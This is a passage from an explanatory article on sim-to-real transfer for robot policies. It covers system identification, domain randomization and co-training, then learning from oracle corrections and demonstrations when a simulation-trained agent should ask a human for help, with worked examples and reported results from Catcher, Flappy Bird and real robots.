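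| Learned actuator or residual model | The simulator gains a learned correction | Commands paired with the real motion that followed | Motor behaviour, flexing and airflow that the equations omit |
| Domain randomization | The policy trains in many simulated worlds | None in principle; measurements to set sensible ranges | Remaining uncertainty about parameters, noise and appearance |
| Adaptation from recent history | The policy estimates current conditions as it acts | Simulated episodes with hidden, changing conditions | Payload, friction or wear that shows in the motion |
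| Real-to-sim reconstruction | The simulated scene | Photographs, video or scans of the site | Wrong layout, geometry or appearance |
| Co-training | The mix of training data | Real demonstrations as well as simulated ones | Visual and physical mismatches together |

### Measuring the machine

*System identification* adjusts a simulator's parameters until it reproduces real measurements. In its Bayesian form,

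$$p(\xi \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \xi)\, p(\xi),$$

where ξ stands for the parameters and *D* for the real recordings. The prior *p*(ξ) expresses what the engineers believed beforehand, for example from a datasheet. The likelihood *p*(*D* | ξ) is the probability of the recordings if those parameter values were correct. Multiplying them gives the *posterior*, a probability for each possible set of values, which keeps track of what the data leave undecided.

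Aljalbout and colleagues illustrate this ambiguity with a robot pushing a block across a table. A heavier block and a rougher table both increase the resistance. At constant speed, a 1-kilogram block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 needs a push of 3.9 newtons, and so does a 2-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.2. Repeating slow pushes cannot distinguish the two cases, but accelerating the block at 1 metre per second squared can, because the lighter block then needs 4.9 newtons and the heavier one 5.9. *Physical AI* therefore recommends fast reversals to measure motors, controlled pushes to measure friction and loaded lifts to measure inertia.

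Tuning parameters can't correct a simulator that lacks the relevant mechanism. The monograph gives a hypothetical example of a fleet of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the robots approach and grip the drawer correctly, but it stalls. It opens easily in a simulated copy of the kitchen, so the error is probably in the simulated drawer. Engineers pull the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper and find a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulator omits. They add both to the simulator, fit their strengths to the measurements, and retrain the policy with small variations around those values. They then test the policy on drawers that weren't used in the fitting, because data used to fit a simulator can't also show that the fit is accurate.

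### Learning a correction

When the missing physics is hard to write down, engineers can train a neural network to supply it. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues did this for a four-legged robot with an *actuator network* that predicted each motor's torque from recent commands and joint positions. A *residual model* corrects the simulator as a whole. Some residual models adjust the simulator's output, for example by adding the aerodynamic forces that a standard model of a fast drone leaves out. Others adjust the action it receives as input, including the motor correction that Fey and colleagues trained for their running humanoid and the main method of *ASAP*.

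Gao and colleagues started by training policies in simulation to imitate human movements, and ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid while a motion-capture system recorded the result. They then trained a second network, the *delta action model*, to change each recorded action so that the simulated robot ended up where the real one had. With this correction π<sup>Δ</sup> in place, the simulator computes the next state as

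$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\ a_t + \pi^{\Delta}(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for instance, the correction learns to weaken the leg commands, so the simulated robot can no longer make jumps that the real one can't. The researchers then froze the correction and trained the original policy further in the corrected simulator. They put the new policy on the robot without the correction, which was only needed to make the simulated motors behave like the real ones.

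Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded motions, and recording the agile movements overheated the motors and damaged two robots. Gao and colleagues therefore corrected only four ankle joints, for which 100 recordings were enough. The average position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres (18 percent) on a kick that was among the recorded motions, and from 159 to 112 millimetres (30 percent) on a balancing celebration that was not. Both reductions are smaller than the "up to 52.7%" in the paper's conclusion. On hardware, they compared the method only with the original policy, so the paper's evidence that it beats system identification comes from transfer between simulators.

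### How wide to randomize

*Domain randomization* prepares the policy for the error that remains. Before an episode, the training program draws parameters ξ from a distribution *p*, and training looks for the policy with the best average return over all the draws:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\pi_\theta; \xi)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers. Designers can randomize masses, friction, delays, sensor noise, textures and lighting, sometimes over very wide ranges. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplied the default stiffness and damping of a robot's joints by random factors between 0.3 and 3.0.

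The training range determines what the policy learns. Suppose a warehouse robot has to stop for people who step out from behind shelves 1 metre ahead. Ignoring reaction time, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2μ*g*) to stop from speed *v*, where μ is the floor's friction coefficient and *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared, so its highest safe speed is √(2μ*g*) metres per second. The robot can't detect how slippery a floor is, and collisions carry such a large penalty that the policy learns to stop in time on every floor in its training range.

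The engineers measure a friction coefficient of 0.6 in their laboratory and randomize it between 0.55 and 0.65 in training. The policy learns to drive at 3.3 metres per second. On one warehouse's polished floor, where the coefficient is 0.4, the robot needs 1.4 metres to stop and hits the person in front of it. The engineers widen the range to between 0.05, about the value for wet ice, and 1.0. Now the policy drives at 1 metre per second everywhere and takes 100 seconds to cover 100 metres. The engineers then measure the floors of all the warehouses and find coefficients between 0.4 and 0.7. A policy trained on this range drives at 2.8 metres per second, which is safe on every floor, and covers 100 metres in 36 seconds.

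Training maximizes average reward, so with a milder penalty the policy would accept some collisions on the slipperiest floors in exchange for speed. The shape of the distribution therefore matters as well as its range. *Physical AI* notes that a range that includes the true value is of little use if the distribution gives that value almost no probability.

Published comparisons show the same trade-off. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) trained walking policies with narrow, intermediate and wide randomization ranges, and their errors in following a commanded forward speed were 0.35, 0.20 and 0.27 metres per second, respectively. On simulated control tasks with altered physics, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that narrow randomization often did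 better than no randomization, but wider ranges could undo the gain. The best width depended on the task and the learning algorithm, so a range that worked on one robot is only a starting point for another.

Theory offers little help in choosing. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) points out that the known mathematical bounds on the gap under randomization assume a finite set of actions, whereas most robots have a continuous range of actions. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends identifying the important dynamics first, randomizing the remaining uncertainty, and testing the policy on parameter values not used in training. It also warns against implausible combinations of parameters, which can teach the policy to ignore differences that matter.

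A policy learns a wide randomization range more easily in stages. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) multiplied all its randomization ranges by a coefficient that started at 0 and could rise to 1. The coefficient rose by 0.01 after each episode in which the robot stayed upright and kept close to its commanded speed, and fell by 0.01 otherwise.

### Adapting during the task

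The warehouse robot drives at the same speed on every floor only because it has no estimate of the floor's friction. It could get one by braking firmly once and measuring how quickly it slows. A policy that used this estimate could drive at 3.7 metres per second where the friction coefficient is 0.7 and slow to 2.8 where it is 0.4. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) argues for estimating hidden parameters from past observations because randomization alone tends to produce overly conservative policies when conditions vary widely.

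*Rapid motor adaptation*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021, does this with two networks alongside the policy. In simulation, where the true friction and payload are known, the first network compresses them into a short code, and the policy learns to act on that code. The second network learns to estimate the same code from recent observations and actions. Only the second network and the policy run on the robot. Training episodes have to include changes such as a payload added halfway through, so that the system learns to revise its estimate.

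Even so, a robot that has not yet braked on a new floor has no data on that floor's friction, and it may need that data for its first stop.

### Rebuilding scenes and mixing in real data

Randomization varies training around a nominal scene, which has to resemble the place where the robot will work. *Real-to-sim* methods build that scene from photographs, video or scans. They have to recover the shapes of objects, how doors and drawers move, and how everything looks from each camera position. A common technique for appearance is Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small translucent blobs fitted to photographs. The result can look almost real, but it needs separate collision shapes before a robot can touch anything in it, and a drawer's weight cannot be read from a photograph.

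General-purpose AI models have begun to automate this work. *Physical AI* describes Agentic RSR, in which a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned video of a workspace into a simulated scene and wrote a control program by testing it there. Of 18 tasks, 10 succeeded in simulation, and 8 of those also succeeded on real robots. Results on Video2World, a benchmark with 222 reconstruction problems, are less encouraging. The best of nine agent systems reached 25.5 percent task success, against 58.8 percent for reconstructions made with human help. GPT-6 Astra recovered object shapes more accurately than any other agent but reached only 10.7 percent task success, so accurate shapes did not guarantee a scene in which a robot could do the task.

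*Co-training* keeps the imperfect simulated data and adds real data to them. It is most common in imitation learning, where the policy learns to copy demonstrated actions instead of maximizing a reward. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) writes the training objective as a weighted sum of the errors on the two sources:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

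The weight α matters because simulated data are much more plentiful than real data. If a laboratory pooled 50 real and 2,000 simulated demonstrations, the real ones would make up only 2.4 percent of the total. Across tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid, adding simulated data improved real-world performance by 38 percent on average.

*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) tested 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones, at several relative weights. According to a summary in *Physical AI*, simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless real data were added too. Improving the simulator's physics helped more than making its images more realistic. Surprisingly, the best policies could distinguish simulated images from real ones, and a modest visual difference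 between the two improved performance. A later analysis suggests that this distinction helps because the policy can then match its actions to the physics of each setting.

### Hardware results since the Rubik's Cube

In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube. Its *automatic domain randomization* widened the range of each randomized simulation parameter whenever the policy performed well enough within the current range, so the simulations became more varied as the hand improved. In ten trials, the hand solved cubes that needed 15 face rotations six times and the hardest cubes, which needed 26, twice. A conventional algorithm chose the rotations and sensors in the cube reported its state, so the policy only had to learn to handle the cube, which still took months of large-scale training.

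Aljalbout and colleagues cite Kaufmann and colleagues' 2023 racing drone, which beat champion pilots, as a success for both system identification and randomization. Combining the two makes sense for a race, because randomizing over very wide ranges would make the policy too cautious to win.

Work since then has moved towards whole-body movement, as in *ASAP*, and towards tasks that depend on contact. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning decides where the robot should touch an object, and a model-based controller works out the contact motion. The policy went from a simulation with an abstract robot to hardware without further training. In the pushing tasks, most objects reached their targets in every trial. In a harder task, the robot used its surroundings to reposition an object and succeeded 88 percent of the time. In the hardware comparison,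 a single policy trained to do everything succeeded 35 percent of the time, and the controller without the learned policy never succeeded. The researchers think that vision tracking errors caused most of the remaining failures in the harder task.

Precision remains difficult. In the assembly trials of *Play2Perfect*, a multi-fingered hand inserted a part in 10 of 10 attempts with 10 millimetres of clearance, 9 of 10 with 2 millimetres, and 6 of 10 with half a millimetre. With so few attempts, the drop from 9 to 6 could be due to chance. But most failures came during the final contact, when the hand could block the camera's view and small errors in simulated contact mattered most.

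Researchers describe many of these results as *zero-shot*, meaning that the policy received no further training on the physical robot. They may still have used real data to measure parameters, scan the scene or choose which version of the policy to test. *Physical AI* asks researchers to report these uses because they affect how much of a success can be credited to simulation.

### What remains, and whether it will stay rare

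Randomization covers only the variations that someone has included. *HuMBLE* (2026) had already randomized its simulator, but found that the policy kept the robot's ankles too stiff only when the final walking policy ran on a physical Unitree G1. It then added uneven ground to the training, a simple fix that exposed the policy to a wider range of ankle angles.

None of the remedies lets the agent observe a feature that is missing from its input. In the running example, the agent loses half a point on average per large white vehicle if it drives on, and about one point if it pulls over. Suppose the designers randomize the traffic so that 1 in 100 of these vehicles is an ambulance instead of 1 in 1,000, but the agent still can't distinguish an ambulance from a van. Driving on now loses 5 points on average, so the policy learns to pull over for every large white vehicle. On real roads, it will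 then avoid the rare serious error of not pulling over for an ambulance, but it will pull over unnecessarily for every van and lose about one point per vehicle instead of half a point.

Some evidence suggests that such cases will become too rare to matter much. Training in simulation alone is already routine for legged robots. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to humanoids that walk and handle objects. They rebuilt real scenes from smartphone images, collected 45 demonstrations from people steering a simulated robot, and expanded these into 4,800. Policies trained only on these data completed 66.7 percent of full tasks on a real humanoid, 20 percentage points more than policies trained on real demonstrations in matched configurations. Across five settings that tested generalization, success rose from 23 to 69 percent without additional real demonstrations.

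According to *Physical AI*, a robot model pretrained on InternData-A1's 630,000 simulated trajectories matched a model of the same design trained largely on data from real robots. If coding agents learn to build reliable scenes from video, designers may need hours instead of weeks to simulate newly discovered situations, such as those involving ambulances, polished floors or soft-close drawers.

The trend is strongest in tasks that depend on geometry and less certain in tasks that depend on contact. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), adding more simulated data raised one model's real-world success rate from 0.5 to 0.7 on the hardest task, while another method stayed at zero on the two harder tasks whatever the mix of data. A humanoid that completes two thirds of its tasks still fails often. Tests also don't show how a policy would respond to situations they leave out, such as encountering an ambulance.

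Better simulators should make queries less frequent, which is a good reason to improve them first, but they do not make it easier to recognise when a query is necessary. If a robot needs help once in 10,000 tasks instead of once in 100, its operators save a lot of time. They also see a hundredth as many failures over the same number of tasks, so they have less evidence of what the next one will look like.

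## Learning from an oracle's feedback where the policy will fail

When failures are too rare for operators to anticipate the next one, an oracle can help by judging the policy's choices on the real system before anyone relies on the policy. Ramakrishnan and colleagues introduced a method in 2018, and extended it in 2020, that uses these judgements to train the blind-spot model. During execution, the agent follows its unchanged policy until the model predicts a blind spot, then asks the oracle what to do.

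### One unacceptable case is enough

Let *φ*(*s*) be the observation that the agent receives in real state *s*. Let *U*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if the oracle considers action *a* unacceptable in that state, and 0 otherwise. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define an observation *o* as a blind spot if

$$\exists\, s \in S_{\text{real}} \ \text{ such that } \ \varphi(s) = o \ \text{ and } \ U\big(s, \pi_{\text{sim}}(o)\big) = 1,$$

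where π<sub>sim</sub> is the policy learned in simulation. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so a single such state is enough.

Whether an observation is a blind spot depends on what the agent can see, the policy, and the oracle's standards. Suppose the car pulled over for every large white vehicle. An oracle that tolerates unnecessary stops would always accept this, so the observation would not be a blind spot. A stricter oracle that accepts only the best action would object whenever the vehicle was a van. For that oracle, the observation would be a blind spot whichever action the policy chose.

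The definition also doesn't depend on how often the dangerous situation occurs. An observation is a blind spot whether one in a thousand or half of the situations that produce it are dangerous. This is appropriate for cases like ambulances, but it means that no number of good outcomes can prove an observation safe.

The oracle can supply only a limited number of labels, so many observations will have none. The method therefore assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent observes. For example, a car that can't recognise an ambulance may still detect that a vehicle is large and white. The blind-spot model can then learn to flag large, white vehicles, including on roads where the oracle has never given feedback.

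### Corrections, demonstrations and noisy labels

With *corrections*, the agent acts while the oracle watches. If the agent is about to do something unacceptable, the oracle stops it and specifies a different action, and the agent labels its current observation "unacceptable". If the oracle doesn't interrupt, the agent labels the observation "acceptable". With *demonstrations*, the oracle acts, and at each step the agent compares the oracle's action with the one it would have taken. It labels the observation "acceptable" if the two actions agree and "unacceptable" if they differ.

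Both kinds of feedback contain *state-representation noise*, because the oracle judges the true state but the agent can only record the judgement under its own observation. A car might receive 40 acceptable labels for "large white vehicle behind" and then one unacceptable label, all of them correct. If the labels came from corrections by a reliable oracle, the one unacceptable label proves that the observation is a blind spot, even though the 40 acceptable labels had made that less likely.

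Demonstrations add *action-mismatch noise*. If the oracle changes lanes now and the agent would have done so two seconds later, both choices may be fine, but the agent still labels its own action unacceptable. An agent that trusted every such label would ask for help far too often. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore also tested *reviewed demonstrations*, in which the agent asks the oracle about each mismatch afterwards. This removes the action-mismatch noise but leaves the state-representation noise.

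The two kinds of feedback also cover different situations. Corrections come from situations the agent's own policy leads to, at least until the oracle intervenes, while demonstrations come from those the oracle chooses, and a good oracle avoids trouble. To measure the effect of this bias, the researchers added comparison conditions in which a program drew the states at random, though they acknowledge that no person would give feedback this way.

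Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected demonstrations to take less effort than corrections, because corrections require someone to watch the agent constantly. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) argues that corrections are easier when people can choose when to give them and don't have to catch every mistake. Suggesting one better action takes less thought than producing a whole demonstration, especially if the person and the robot have different senses and ways of moving. But people may then leave mistakes uncorrected, so the blind-spot method could not treat an uninterrupted step as acceptable.

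### Combining contradictory labels

Before training the blind-spot model, the method has to turn each observation's mixed labels into an estimate of whether it is a blind spot. Take corrections first. Suppose that a share α of all observations are blind spots, which is the *prior*, and that a share *q* of the situations behind each blind spot are dangerous. A safe observation always produces acceptable labels, and a blind spot produces one with probability 1 − *q*. After *k* acceptable labels and no unacceptable ones, Bayes' rule gives

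$$P(\text{blind spot}) = \frac{\alpha(1-q)^k}{\alpha(1-q)^k + (1-\alpha)}.$$

With a prior of 0.1 and five acceptable labels, the probability falls to 1.8 percent if 30 percent of the look-alike situations are dangerous. If 5 percent are dangerous, it falls only to 7.9 percent, and reaching 1.8 percent takes 35 acceptable labels. For the white vehicles, of which one in a thousand is an ambulance, five acceptable labels leave the probability at almost exactly 10 percent, and reaching 1.8 percent takes about 1,800 labels.

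In practice, nobody knows α or *q* beforehand. Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate them with the *Dawid-Skene algorithm*, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating how often different observers make errors. Without using the right answers, the algorithm alternates between estimating which observations are blind spots and estimating how noisy the labels are, using each result to improve the other.

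Let *n*<sub>im</sub> be the number of labels of kind *m* (acceptable or unacceptable) for observation *i*, and let *L*<sub>ij</sub> be the current estimate of the probability that observation *i* belongs to class *j* (safe or blind spot). The algorithm starts by setting *L* to the share of each label, so an observation with one unacceptable label out of five starts with a 20 percent probability of being a blind spot. It then estimates the label rates Ψ, known as the confusion matrix, and the prior α:

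$$\Psi_{jm} = \frac{\sum_i L_{ij}\, n_{im}}{\sum_{m'}\sum_i L_{ij}\, n_{im'}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{ij}.$$

Here Ψ<sub>jm</sub> is the share of class *j*'s labels that are of kind *m*, and *N* is the number of observations. With these estimates, the algorithm applies Bayes' rule to each observation again:

$$L_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_j \prod_m \Psi_{jm}^{\,n_{im}}}{\sum_{j'} \alpha_{j'} \prod_m \Psi_{j'm}^{\,n_{im}}}.$$

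The algorithm repeats the two steps until its estimates stop changing. For corrections and reviewed demonstrations, Ramakrishnan and colleagues fix the safe row of Ψ at 100 percent acceptable, so a single unacceptable label proves that an observation is a blind spot. They can't do this for unreviewed demonstrations, because safe observations also produce mismatches. Suppose the algorithm finds that 20 percent of labels are unacceptable for safe observations and 60 percent for blind spots, and the prior probability of a blind spot is again 0.1. An observation with two unacceptable labels out of five then has an 11 percent chance of being a blind spot, and one with four out of five has an 82 percent chance.

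The algorithm uses one set of label rates for all blind spots, which is a weakness when some are dangerous much less often than others. If most blind spots in the data are dangerous 30 percent of the time, it will apply that rate to the white vehicles too. Five acceptable labels will then lower the estimated probability that the white vehicles are a blind spot to 1.8 percent, when it should still be about 10 percent.

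### From labels to a query

The agent now has an estimated class, and a confidence in that estimate, for each observation in the feedback. To predict the classes of other observations, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a *random forest*, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Labels with higher confidence get more weight in training.

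Blind spots are usually rare. If they make up 5 percent of the data, a classifier that labels everything safe is right 95 percent of the time but never detects a blind spot. The researchers therefore repeat the blind-spot examples in the training data until both classes are equally common. This *oversampling* helps the forest detect blind spots, but it also inflates the probabilities it assigns to them.

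To compensate, they hold back 30 percent of the data and set an alarm threshold so that the share of held-back observations that score above it equals the prior estimated by the Dawid-Skene algorithm. With a prior of 0.1 and 300 held-back observations, the 30 with the highest scores count as blind spots. During execution, the agent queries the oracle whenever its observation scores above the threshold.

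The number of queries therefore depends on an estimated prior that may be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 observations are blind spots, but the algorithm estimates a prior of 0.04. The threshold will then mark only 40 observations as blind spots, so even a forest that ranks every observation perfectly will miss 60. The threshold also ignores how bad a mistake is compared with a query, although Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that designers could lower it where mistakes are worse.

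### Catcher and Flappy Bird

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two video games, with one version of each game as the simulator and a modified version as the real world. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. In training, it earns more the closer the paddle is to the fruit. In the modified game, the left half of the screen works the same way, but some fruits on the right are bad. When a fruit is bad, the agent earns more for staying away and loses 100 points for being directly underneath. The agent observes the positions of the paddle and the fruit, but not whether the fruit is bad. Because bad fruits fall only on the right, the blind-spot model can learn from the fruit's position.

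In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. It earns 10 points for each pipe it passes, loses 10 for a crash, and gains a tenth of a point whenever it flies above a certain height, so it learns to fly high and swoop down to the low gaps. In the modified game, some pipes are copper, and low copper pipes can cause strong winds. Near copper pipes, the agent instead earns the small bonus for flying low and loses 100 points for flying high. The agent observes the pipes' heights but not their material.

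The oracle was a program. The researchers trained another agent on the modified game with full information, which gave them *Q*(*s*, *a*), the return to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well afterwards. The cost of a mistake is the difference between the best action's value and the chosen action's value:

$$\Delta Q = Q(s, a^*) - Q(s, a).$$

A *strict* oracle accepted only the best action. A *lenient* oracle ranked all possible mistakes by severity and objected only to the worst 5 percent in Catcher and the worst 30 percent in Flappy Bird.

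### Where the labels come from matters more than their noise

The researchers measured predictions by the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most blind spots and raises few false alarms. In Catcher with a strict oracle, labels from random states gave an F1 score above 0.99, with or without action-mismatch noise. Corrections and both kinds of demonstration gave only about 0.48. The Dawid-Skene algorithm could thus remove almost all noise when labels covered every part of the game evenly, but it could not make up for parts that the feedback missed.

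Corrections scored highest among the realistic kinds of feedback when the oracle was lenient, meaning that it interrupted the agent only when an action was very dangerous. On observations that appeared in the feedback, corrections scored 0.64, demonstrations 0.21 and reviewed demonstrations 0.08. On new observations, the scores were 0.52, 0.27 and 0.15. With a lenient oracle, the agent gets close to danger before it is corrected, so corrections produce labels there, while demonstrations never come near a bad fruit.

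Ramakrishnan and colleagues also compared the Dawid-Skene algorithm with a majority vote. A majority vote works badly for finding blind spots because it marks an observation as safe even if 40 labels are acceptable and one is not. Dawid-Skene did much better than the vote on random states and better on demonstrations by a strict oracle. On demonstrations judged by a lenient oracle, where many safe observations carried mismatch labels, it did no better.

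### Why reviewing the demonstrations backfired

The agent's performance when it uses the model to ask for help matters more than the model's prediction scores. The table gives the results in Flappy Bird.

| How the agent learned when to ask | Reward, strict oracle | Steps queried | Reward, lenient oracle | Steps queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
| Corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
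| Demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
| Never asks | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |

With a lenient oracle, an agent that never asked for help scored about 329 points lower than one that always asked. An agent trained on corrections closed 58 percent of this gap while querying the oracle on 14 percent of its steps, and one trained on demonstrations closed 39 percent while querying on 23 percent. These are useful gains for so few queries, but both agents still scored far below zero. The penalty for a crash is only 10 points, so they must still have flown high past copper pipes fairly often.

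Reviewed demonstrations had cleaner labels than unreviewed ones, but with a lenient oracle, they made the agent perform worse than if it had never asked for help. At the start of a demonstration, the oracle was already flying low towards the copper pipe. The agent would have flown higher, which was still acceptable at that point, so the review changed the labels for these mismatches to "acceptable". As a result, the agent did not ask for help at the start, flew high and reached dangerous positions that no demonstration had covered.

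The same thing happened in Catcher. The oracle moved away from a bad fruit while it was still far off, when the agent's habit of moving towards it did no immediate harm. Without a review, the agent treated these mismatches as dangerous, asked for help early, and was told to move away. These false alarms kept it in the part of the game that the oracle had shown it. After a review, the agent treated the mismatches as safe, moved towards the fruit, and reached states for which it had no labels.

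This explains why the reviewed agent did about as badly as one that never asks, but not why it scored 57 points lower. The researchers report no margins of error, so the difference may be chance, or the occasional borrowed action may have put the bird in positions that the agent's own policy handled worse. The problem disappeared with a strict oracle, because it rejects every action that differs from the best one and the review changed almost nothing.

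### Better labels, lower reward

The 2018 experiments assumed that the oracle always demonstrated the best action and that the agent had learned the best policy for the simulator. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in Catcher, using 50,000 labels from demonstrations. The imperfect oracle picked at random among acceptable actions, and the imperfect agent had less time to train.

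| Oracle's demonstrations | Agent's policy | Accuracy of aggregated labels | Reward | Steps queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 0.48 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Imperfect | Optimal | 0.93 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Imperfect | 0.39 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Imperfect | Imperfect | 0.94 | 17.7 | 9% |

With the optimal agent, an imperfect oracle nearly doubled the accuracy of the aggregated labels but lowered the agent's score by 55 points. The labels were less accurate with a perfect oracle because of how the Dawid-Skene algorithm forms its two groups. When the oracle and the agent both play perfectly, they never disagree on the left of the screen, where the game is the same as in training. On the right, they sometimes disagree even where the agent's choice is safe. The clearest split in the labels is therefore between observations with no mismatches and those with some. The algorithm separates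 them there, so it groups many safe observations on the right with the blind spots.

An oracle that picks among acceptable actions at random disagrees with the agent on both sides of the screen. All safe observations then have a similar, moderate share of mismatches, while blind spots have a clearly higher share. Given enough labels, the algorithm separates the two groups well. The resulting classifier ranked a randomly chosen blind spot as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe observation 96 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the classifier trained on optimal demonstrations.

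The reward fell because the algorithm now underestimated the prior. This raised the alarm threshold, so the agent asked the oracle for help about half as often and missed blind spots that its classifier had ranked correctly. More labels made the problem worse by increasing the algorithm's confidence in its low estimate. The agent trained on optimal demonstrations had poorer labels but asked early and often, and the oracle's answers kept it away from bad fruits altogether.

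To check this explanation, Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave both agents the true prior. The one trained on imperfect demonstrations then earned much more than the other. Nobody would know the true prior in practice, so they also tried combining the two kinds of demonstration. They used a third of the labels on optimal demonstrations to estimate the prior cautiously, and the rest on imperfect ones to learn which observations were dangerous. This did much better than imperfect demonstrations alone, but it requires an oracle that can play perfectly on request and then play less well.

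According to the paper's abstract, relaxing both assumptions improved the models' performance, which is true of label accuracy and F1 scores. The reward fell from 44.9 to 17.7, although the agent also asked for help only a third as often. The high reward of the imperfect agent with an optimal oracle is also partly a quirk of the game. An agent that is worse at catching good fruit moves less reliably towards bad fruit too, so it loses less reward before it asks for help.

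### Labels for places the agent never reached

Corrections have the opposite weakness to demonstrations. They show what the agent does wrong, but the oracle steers the agent away before it reaches the most dangerous positions, so it collects no labels there. In Catcher, an agent trained on corrections did badly when a game began with the paddle close to a bad fruit.

As an experiment, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent continue after each mistake and only recorded the labels. This made the blind-spot model much better, but on a real road it would mean letting the car block the ambulance. To try to get the same labels safely, they used the corrections data to estimate a *transition model*, which gives the probability of each next observation after an action. Each time the oracle marked an action as unacceptable, they used this model to work out where the agent would probably have gone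 over the next few steps, and labeled those observations unacceptable too.

For example, suppose the oracle stops the paddle three positions away from a bad fruit. The transition model predicts that the paddle would have been two positions away after one more step and one position away after two, so both predicted observations get an unacceptable label without the paddle going there. In Catcher, propagating labels this way did about as well as the unsafe method. In Flappy Bird, an agent that learned from corrections alone earned much less reward than one that always asked, and propagating the labels narrowed the gap.

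Some of the propagated labels will be wrong, because the agent might have recovered or the transition model might be inaccurate. These errors make the agent ask more often than necessary, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider acceptable if the errors are few. The transition model also predicts the agent's limited observations, so it averages over good and bad fruits that look the same.

Adding a small amount of supervised practice to demonstrations can help. In Catcher, the researchers started with 250 labels from demonstrations and added increasing numbers of labels from corrections, including propagated labels. This considerably improved both the predictions and the reward. The gain was similar in Flappy Bird, starting from 1,000 labels. Corrections helped where reviewing the demonstrations had hurt, because they supplied labels from new places, while the review only changed existing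 labels.

### How far the evidence reaches

These experiments used no physical machines, and the simulated oracle answered immediately. A person who judged one action per second would need almost 14 hours to supply the 50,000 labels used in the 2020 comparison. People also react late, so the agent may link a correction to the wrong action. In a 2019 follow-up, Ramakrishnan and colleagues considered people who have blind spots of their own.

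The games describe each moment with three or five numbers, so the same observation comes up often and collects several labels, but camera images almost never repeat exactly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest grouping similar images before combining their labels, but someone then has to decide what counts as similar. If the grouping puts every vehicle together, the car will ask about all of them, while very fine groups will each have too few labels for the Dawid-Skene algorithm.

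The assumption that blind spots correlate with observable features is harder to check. Both games satisfy it by design, because their blind spots depend on the side of the screen or the height of the pipe. If the agent could not distinguish ambulances from ordinary traffic, the blind-spot model could only flag all traffic or none of it. Labels collected in one place can also be misleading elsewhere. A model trained in a city with white ambulances would not flag yellow ones.

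### Feedback from people watching real robots

Later researchers replaced hand-picked features with neural networks that process images. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a small wheeled robot on pavements while a person followed with a remote control. The person took over (*disengaged* the robot) when it hit something, was about to hit something, or drove into the street or a driveway. This happened 1,926 times in 17.4 kilometres, or about once every 9 metres. A neural network learned to predict whether the person would take over, given a camera image and a planned series of steering commands.

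Two parts of the training resemble the blind-spot method. Half the examples in every batch ended in a disengagement, which serves the same purpose as oversampling. Kahn and colleagues also extended each disengagement label to the steps that would have followed, assuming that a robot in trouble stays in trouble. This is a cruder form of label propagation without a transition model. The robot used the predictions to choose steering commands that would avoid a takeover, but never to ask for help. It drove better than robots trained with two standard methods. Steering away from trouble works if the same available action is right in all the situations that look alike, which is not true of the ambulance and the van.

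In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) had robots ask people for help. They treated each human intervention as a sign that the person expected a failure, and trained a classifier on the moments just before it, so the robot didn't have to fail to produce training data. A second network predicted what would happen over the next ten steps, which let the robot call a person before it reached a dangerous position. People watched the robot continuously in the first round, and in later rounds they stepped in when it asked.

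In the third round, the robot and its human helper packed coffee pods successfully 92.5 percent of the time and assembled gears 82.9 percent of the time. With ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method of deciding when to ask for help, they succeeded 57.5 and 70.0 percent of the time, with a similar number of interventions. These results show that labels from human interventions can guide queries on physical robots with cameras. They are weaker evidence about blind spots, because Liu and colleagues did not set out to test situations that look identical to the robot. Their classifier could in principle learn to flag such situations, since its labels come from people who may see more than the robot does.

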